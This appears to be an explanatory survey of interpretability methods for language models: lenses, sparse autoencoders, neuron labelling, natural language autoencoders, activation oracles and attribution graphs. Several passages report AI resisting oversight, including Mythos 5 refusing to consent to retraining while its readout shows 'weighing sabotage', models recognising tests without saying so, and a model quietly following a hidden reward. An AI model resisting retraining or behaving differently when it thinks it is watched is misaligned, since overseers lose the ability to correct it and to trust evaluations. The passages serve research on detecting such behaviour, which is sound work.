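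This fits with the lens covering only a small part of an activation. The researchers built vectors for many concepts without using the lens, then split each one into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Yet when they asked the model to pick an item from a category and swapped the lens part of its choice for another item's, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

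The evidence so far comes mostly from Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't inspect. But Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

### What the words leave out

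The lens has one vector per token, so it can only show concepts that have a one-token name. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A concept with no short name may not appear at all. The list also has no grammar to connect the words, so the reader can't tell whether "spider", "legs" and "eight" belong to one thought or to three.

The words also overlap in meaning. After a model had read only the word "shark", its readings included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Around 25 lens vectors are active at a typical position, but Dehaene and colleagues point out that several of them may describe aspects of one object or scene. They cite a later analysis that found one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. It is probably best to treat a reading as a loose description of a few ideas and not to rely much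 on any single word.

The lens certainly causes some of the noise in the early layers, but nobody knows yet whether the rest comes from the models themselves. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some positions contribute very noisy slopes that distort the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, and it recovers the middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

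*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single matrix with the model's own remaining layers. It runs the chosen activation through them but blocks information from other positions, so the reading depends on that activation alone. On five image-recognition tasks with the model Qwen3-VL-8B, the right word was among the top ten 55% of the time, averaged over layers, against 25% for an older method called Patchscopes. The word first appeared about 31% of the way through the model on average, compared with 56% previously. Early layers therefore seem to hold concepts that simpler readings miss. But the remaining layers can do a good deal of computation themselves, so a word that iLens recovers from an early layer may be one that the model would normally compute only later.

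### Sparse autoencoders

A lens starts from words and finds a direction for each, whereas an SAE starts from activations and finds the directions that best account for them, including ones that no single word describes. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of SAE features align with the part of the activation their lens covers. The others are mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping.

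An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for each feature i on its list, and the decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here eᵢ is the pattern the encoder looks for, bᵢ sets how strong the match must be, dᵢ is the feature's direction, with length 1, and b is a constant vector. The list is usually much longer than the activation. Training adjusts all these numbers over a very large set of activations to make the following loss as small as possible:

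loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term penalises a poor copy of x. The other term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without it, the network could copy x perfectly through some meaningless mixture of features. The penalty makes the network represent each activation as a few features from the list, as we would expect if the model had packed many rare concepts into a small space.

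The penalty also shrinks the readings. If a single concept is present at strength s, the loss for a reading f is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a concept of strength 1 gets a reading of 0.9, and any concept weaker than 0.1 gets a reading of zero. Some newer SAEs avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using the penalty, but they still drop the weaker ones.

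Concepts can also be missed because one includes another. Suppose every text about penguins contains "bird" and "penguin", each at strength 1 and in directions at right angles to each other. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation equally well at strength 1.41, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a penguin feature that includes "bird", while the ordinary bird feature stays at zero on penguins. Someone using the bird feature to search for texts about birds would miss the ones about penguins, with no warning. Rare concepts can be missed too, because a concept that appears once in ten million tokens barely affects the average loss and may never get its own feature.

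An SAE can produce sensible features from a model that has learnt nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Researchers have since obtained plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks from SAEs, probes and several other methods. Text has its own structure, which a random network may pass on, so readable features are poor evidence that a model learnt them. Researchers need to show that the features explain a trained model better than features from the same procedure explain an untrained one.

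### Feature pages and automatic labels

SAE training produces numbered features without names. Neuronpedia gives each one a page where people can work out what it stands for:

- The top activations are the passages on which the feature was strongest, with the tokens that set it off.
- The top logits are the tokens that the feature makes more likely, which amounts to a logit-lens reading of the feature's direction.
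- The activation density shows how often the feature is active, and at what strengths.
- A text box lets visitors type in their own sentences and see whether the feature responds.

Visitors can also search more than 50 million features and other vectors by label, or enter a text to see which ones it activates.

People can't label that many features by hand, so language models do most of the labeling. A 2023 OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, set the method that later work followed, applying it to neurons. One model receives the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, with the activation beside each token, and writes a short description. Another model receives that description and new text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score.

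These labels describe what activates a feature or neuron, which may not reveal what it does. Shone and Dunlap point out that the automatic description of the "John" neuron, which adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel, doesn't mention John. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that seemed to have several unrelated functions. In many of these cases it was predicting that the next word would be "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it only used the preceding words.

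A label can also score higher than it should. In a test by Tigges and colleagues, a model given only a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text. "Medical writing" would probably score well as a label for a neuron that responds only to kidney disease, since few random passages are medical at all. The test would need medical passages about other organs to show that the label is too broad.

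### The case for reading neurons

Unlike an SAE's features, the neurons in MLP layers need no extra training and leave nothing out. Shone and Dunlap describe and then dispute three reasons researchers turned away from neurons: a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, concepts seem to change form between layers, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

The biggest problem with interpreting neurons one at a time was that a single neuron could respond to unrelated inputs. A much-discussed neuron in a small language model fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition seemed to explain this, and if it did, nobody could guess which concepts shared a neuron. On this view, researchers have to train something like an SAE to separate the concepts before they can study the model at all.

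Cammarata thinks the evidence for this was weak from the start. The best-known example came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata, who found the example with Chris Olah in 2019, now says no later neuron reads the combination back out. The last layer of InceptionV1 was almost entirely unreadable, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. After ordinary design improvements that kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

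Cammarata has a different account of language-model neurons that seem to mix concepts, in which they often start by detecting one thing and expand to related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

The estimate that 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job depends on counting positive and negative activations separately. In most current models a neuron's activation can be negative, in which case the layer subtracts the neuron's output vector, and Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles". About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says the figures also depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing.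 The figures are much better than those from 2023, but the models, the tools and the definition have all changed since then.

Shone and Dunlap rely less on judgements about what belongs together, because they look at what neurons add to the residual stream. They read each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, then tested the readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. An output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which addresses the concern that concepts change form. Facts are spread out, and researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get one wrong. But the neurons involved generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still follow how the model recalls it.

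Tigges and colleagues have the most direct evidence of how well the descriptions work in practice. They switched off a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that another model had guessed from the neuron's description alone. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. They also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were wrong. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range, and the descriptions were also most accurate there.

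testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, accepts much of this but questions the choice of test text. Interpretability was meant to help people anticipate problems in unexpected situations, and a neuron that behaves predictably on ordinary text may not do so there. There is also the problem of numbers, since inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per token. For a narrow task this may not matter much. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar test.

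The evidence that most neurons have a describable function now looks fairly strong, though much of it comes from Goodfire, which has a stake in models being readable, and from work on a few open models. Neurons exist only in the MLP layers, so researchers still need a lens or an SAE to read the residual stream, and Shone and Dunlap needed the Jacobian lens to read the neurons. Neuronpedia's November release lets outsiders check the claims, but at least 85% of the neurons in it have no explanation yet.

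## Can a model be trained to describe activations in sentences?

A lens produces a list of unconnected words, and an SAE produces numbered features that someone has to label. A language model that took in an activation and wrote a few sentences about it would save the reader most of this work. Training one is hard because there are no known correct descriptions to train on. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gets around this by using a second model that reconstructs the activation from the description, and scoring the description by how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

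*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applied the method to several Claude models at Anthropic. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

### The two halves of an NLA

Both halves start as copies of the model under study, the target, which stays unchanged. The prompt for the first half, the verbalizer, contains an instruction to explain a vector, along with one placeholder token. The software replaces that token's vector with the activation h, scaled to a suitable size, and the verbalizer writes an explanation z of about 500 tokens. It never receives the target's prompt or answer.

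The second half, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one h came from. It reads z, and a simple learned map turns its activation at the last token into a guess at h. Training tries to make the average squared error as small as possible:

loss = average of |h − reconstructor(z)|²

All activations have length 1 here, so only their directions count. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

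FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.5, for example, an NLA with an error of 0.15 would have an FVE of 0.7.

Plain copies of the target model don't work at first, because the verbalizer hasn't been trained on inputs where a middle-layer activation replaces a token's vector, and so it writes nonsense. To give both halves a warm start, the researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points, collected the activation at each cut, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text so far, with instructions to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This usually brought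 the FVE to about 0.3–0.4.

In the main stage of training, which needs no summaries, the verbalizer writes explanations for a batch of activations, and both halves learn from the results. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring its reconstructions closer to the true activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, because gradients can't pass through its choice of words. In the version for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors earn higher rewards. If three explanations have errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it learned in the warm start.

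The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8. The reward doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. At 500 tokens per activation, explaining a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens, so researchers usually read only selected positions. Lin and Chanin (2026) describe a public demonstration on Neuronpedia for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B in *Natural Language Autoencoders*. They also tried giving the Gemma verbalizer the directions of SAE features, and it sometimes produced a reasonable label, though they don't know why this works.

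### A rhyme planned in advance

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A typical second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA explanation kept returning to rabbits. To find out whether the model was really planning the rhyme, the researchers edited the explanation:

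1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout.
2. The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into two activations.
3. The researchers subtracted the first activation from the second, which gave a direction Δ. This should cancel many of the reconstructor's errors, since both versions share them.
4. They added that direction to the residual stream at the line break, with α setting the strength:

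h_new = h + α|h| · Δ/|Δ|

When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in the smaller Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

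The edited explanation contains the word "mouse", so the new direction may just make that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, odd numbers became more common, and a random direction had less effect. The edit didn't specify which number to write, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the situation. But the original behaviour was fragile and apparently couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public API.

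### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that got a reply in Russian mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the NLA explanations already referred to Russian at points in the prompt before that word. The researchers looked at five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the explanations referred to that language well before the model used it, and almost never referred to other foreign languages.

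The model seemed to have inferred from very little evidence that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples. This was a good use of an NLA because the researchers used the explanations to decide where to look and then checked the training data directly, so their conclusion didn't depend on any particular sentence in the explanations being true.

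### Measuring unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without mentioning it. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and didn't. It wrote nothing about being tested, but an NLA explanation contained "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

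Nobody can check such a reading directly, because there is no independent record of what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make a model more or less suspicious, and checked whether the readings changed accordingly. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of the model's response. They counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if another model judged that at least one of the explanations referred to one. This judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

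- **Tests and real use.** More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, against less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.
- **Steering.** The researchers added a direction for "being tested" to the activations, or subtracted it. The readings rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried.
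- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The readings fell or stayed the same on each, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result is probably the weakest of the three, since it mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect a direction the researchers added themselves. The SWE-bench figure is also hard to interpret. The verbalizer is a copy of Claude and can presumably recognise SWE-bench problems, so it might name the benchmark even if the target's activations didn't represent it.

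Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that the percentages don't measure how strongly a model suspects a test. With 50 tokens checked per transcript, a false alarm on one token in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, and it found no sign of suspicion even in tokens right next to an open statement of it.

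In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared NLAs with probes and with asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three methods distinguished tests from real use and gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with one another. Anthropic suggests that they may capture different aspects of awareness, or that some are noisy or flawed.

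Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to supply the missing ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then checked whether tools built without reference to the symbol could predict it from earlier activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best probe had a median score of 0.66 across four datasets, the best version of the Jacobian lens 0.72, and the best activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations) 0.63. The symbol mostly tracked exam-like question formats and seldom appeared on safety tests, so it covers only one kind of awareness. Nobody has yet reported the same test for NLAs. Such a test would be more convincing than another comparison between methods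 that all lack a ground truth.

### Confabulation

The main weakness of NLAs is confabulation, or writing fluent statements that are false. An explanation for the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text didn't include.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations' claims about the input text, since only those can be compared with a known answer. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% about named people or things and 24% about specific details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text's subject.

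The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), one model compared each claim in an explanation with the source text. A second model saw only the explanation and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

| Target model | Claims the source contradicted or didn't support | Correct continuation picked |
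|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

An explanation can therefore be mostly wrong and still contain enough information to identify the text. In one example, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described a passage about someone's real name, but suggested "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" as the name.

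As rules of thumb, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest trusting an explanation's themes more than its details, and treating a claim as more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Removing a true claim from an explanation also tends to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect is too noisy to settle individual cases. Above all, they recommend confirming a finding by other means. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Opus 4.6 gave its own correct answer, 491. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and an attribution graph supported this.

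These rules come from claims about the input text and may not hold for claims about what the model is thinking. In a conversation staged as a ritual, Mythos 5 calmly refused to consent to retraining, while the NLA produced phrases such as "weighing sabotage". Anthropic cautions against treating these phrases as the model's real attitude, because the conversation's theme alone could have prompted them. The essay *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* argues that Anthropic's paper was clear about these limits but that its publicity was less careful and included a video that mentioned none of them.

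### Does a good reconstruction make a description true?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, which a false description can do. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a similar point. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The FVE would not change, but the explanations would mislead anyone who read them.

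Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes of this kind by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on ordinary meaning rather than a private code. These tests don't show whether the explanations are true, because a false statement also keeps its meaning when translated.

Denamganaï and Lek et al. both cite an independent experiment that tested how much the warm start matters. The experimenters trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with normal summaries and one with deliberately false ones. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although a model rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. In another version, they ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed that sentence within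 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation. Training seems to remove text that doesn't help reconstruction, but false statements can help. The false summaries still had roughly the right theme and nearly always quoted the last word correctly.

Whether training makes confabulation worse is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant in their Claude NLAs. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" is informative, but the reconstructor's best single guess is the average of the possible directions, which is zero with or without the explanation,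 so the reward doesn't increase. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise, a task in which "east or west" does help. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in confabulation, though it can still reward unsupported claims.

Denamganaï also measured how much the explanations help a language model pick a true account of a conversation over versions with one or two details changed. A score of 0% means the model did no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100% means it was always right. It scored 92–100% with the full transcript, but with NLA explanations it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B.

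Nobody would have needed an NLA in that test, because the transcript was available. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which a reader can't tell from the transcript. A linear probe detected this in the activation, but the hint never appeared in the NLA explanations.

*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought* also tests whether NLAs can reveal reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Open models answered competition math problems immediately, with no written working. Gemma-3-27B solved 45 of the 123 easiest. Before these correct answers, 76% of the explanations contained at least a hint of relevant reasoning, but only 16% looked anything like a chain of thought. Even the hints may be guesses based on the problem and the likely answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw only the problems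 and made up ten explanations for each, the activations could be reconstructed as well from the best of the ten as from the real explanation.

NLAs can still suggest useful hypotheses, as they did for the Russian replies and for AI agents auditing a deliberately misaligned model. But a high FVE is only weak evidence that a particular sentence is true, and the open-model NLAs that outsiders can test seem too unreliable to use alone.

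### Activation oracles

Another way to train a describer is to use questions with known answers. An activation oracle is a copy of the target, lightly retrained, that receives an activation and a question about it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million training examples of three kinds, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists:

- Questions about conversations in which the researchers had given the model an instruction. If they had told it to discuss paradoxes in quantum mechanics, for example, they knew what it was going to talk about.
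- Yes-or-no questions about a text.
- Predicting the words just before or after the activation.

Training an oracle for Llama-3.3-70B took 90 GPU-hours, while the main stage of the NLA for the smaller Gemma-3-27B took 576. The oracles could also interpret activations from a fine-tuned model, although their training had included none. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a model trained to play Taboo, which gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle could extract the word from the model's activations.

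Researchers can ask an oracle about exactly what interests them, but they have to think of the question first. Probably no one would have asked whether Opus 4.6 took an English-speaking user for a Russian. The oracle can also guess an answer from the question rather than the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could shift their oracles' scores by ten percentage points, and that the oracles' false answers were harder to spot than an NLA's.

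*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently made up details when the researchers pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle works out roughly what the nearby text was and answers from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes using better conversation data and activations from several layers and positions at once, which may help with some of these problems.

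An oracle can give a misleading account of a model's reasoning. When researchers gave an oracle for Qwen3-8B the activations from the text of a mathematics problem, it reliably wrote a fluent solution with the right answer. It did so about as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle was probably recovering the problem from the activations and making up the reasoning itself.

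## How can the steps from prompt to answer be traced?

The tools covered so far describe activations one at a time. Even a correct description doesn't explain what produced an activation or what it led to. A model trained to describe activations may invent these steps, as the oracle for Qwen3-8B probably did. An attribution graph shows calculated connections for a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and its edges give the direct effect of each feature on later ones.

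*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to draw such a graph. The team developed the method at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small research model with 18 layers.

### Replacing the feed-forward layers

The MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing these steps. Suppose an early feature stands for Dallas and a later one for Texas. The signal between them passes through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's response depends on everything else in the residual stream, so no single number gives the Dallas feature's contribution to the Texas feature.

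A transcoder avoids this problem. It is built like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing an activation. When the input matches a feature's pattern by more than a threshold, the size of the match becomes the feature's activation. The feature then adds that activation times a fixed direction to the prediction, regardless of what the other features do.

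Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. Models often strengthen the same concept layer after layer, which clutters a graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven containing only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer.

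A model with transcoders in place of its MLPs is called a replacement model. The one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Small errors in early layers grow as they pass through later layers.

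The researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt:

- They run the original model and record how far each transcoder's prediction is from the MLP's true output. They add this difference back as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret it.
- They fix the attention shares, and the factors that rescale the stream, at their values from the original run.

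The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Apart from the features' thresholds, it contains only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so the effect of one feature on another is easy to calculate.

### One edge in numbers

A node is an active feature at a particular token, a token of the prompt, an error, or a possible next token. The edge from a source feature to a target is

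edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The weight measures how well the direction added by the source matches the pattern that activates the target. In an invented example where the stream has two numbers, a "Texas" feature adds the direction (1, 0.5), and a "say Austin" feature responds to the pattern (0.2, 0.6). The weight is 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. If "Texas" has an activation of 4, the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

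If the two features are at different tokens, an attention head has to carry the direction from one token to the other. Before the comparison, the head's matrices transform the direction and the fixed attention share scales it. The full weight is the sum of the contributions from all such routes.

| Source | Activation | Weight to "say Austin" | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
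| "Say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Houston" | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Error node | constant | constant | 0.3 |

The edges in the table add up to 3. If the threshold of "say Austin" is 1, the feature is active with a strength of 3, and these edges account for all of it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs and turns each node's incoming edges into shares. "Texas" supplies 2 out of a total of 4, or 50%. If "say Austin" in turn supplies 60% of the input to the output "Austin", this path gives "Texas" an influence of 30% on the answer. With all the shares in a matrix A, the influence over paths of every length is

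B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used an attribution graph to find out. Visitors to Neuronpedia can repeat the analysis on Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights:

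1. **Generate.** The user types the prompt and clicks "Generate Graph". A few seconds later the graph appears, with the prompt at the bottom and the possible next tokens at the top.
2. **Read.** Clicking a node brings up its strongest inputs and outputs, along with the details from its feature page. Working back from "Austin", the user finds features for Texas and for capital cities, and behind them the words "Dallas" and "capital".
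3. **Group.** Several features stand for Texas, and their differences don't matter for this prompt. The user pins them to a separate pane and merges them into a "supernode". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.
4. **Intervene.** The user clicks "Steer" to change the pinned features and see whether the answer changes.

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) carried out the last step on Gemma 2 2B. They drew a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

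The same swap also produced "Sacramento" in Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it answer with something other than a capital. Haiku therefore seems to reach the answer through Texas, although Lindsey and colleagues found that a shortcut operates alongside this two-step route.

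These tests run in the original model, so a changed answer is good evidence even if the replacement model is inaccurate. But they are easier to pass than they look, because multiplying features by −4 or 10 pushes them far outside their normal range. Ameisen and colleagues suspect such strengths are necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism. A direct edge will also pass almost automatically as long as attention stays fixed, since the edge and the intervention use the same weights. The tests are informative because they show whether the effect continues through later features to the answer, as it did here.

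### The library and the models it covers

Circuit-tracer, the library behind Neuronpedia's graphs, has been open to anyone since May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). It finds graphs, displays them and runs interventions, but it can handle a model only if someone has trained transcoders for all the model's MLP layers. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the download page for version 0.5.0, lists these:

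| Model | Sizes (weights) | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

Gemma 2 2B runs on a free Google Colab GPU with 15 GB of memory, and Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 GB for larger models. Training the transcoders takes far more computing than using them. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B.

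Neuronpedia needs no installation. According to Hanna and colleagues, it draws graphs on demand for two models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Users can also upload graphs from other tools and share them by link. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a newer way to label the features in these graphs, which also checks the tokens that follow a feature's strongest activations. The method changed one label from "citation numbers" to "say 8".

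### How much of the computation do the graphs capture?

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is stricter and measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced through the graph all the way back to the prompt. For one prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was nearly the same at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37 because a single error node can break a long path.

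Pruning loses some more information. On a prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a setting that pruned less left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

These scores don't measure whether a person will learn anything from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say the examples they published are successes and cover only a small part of the model's mechanisms. When Ameisen and colleagues graphed an obfuscated request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

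Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features that switch off when it recognises a name. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that these features are missing from the graph, for example by comparing it with one for the invented name "Michael Batkin".

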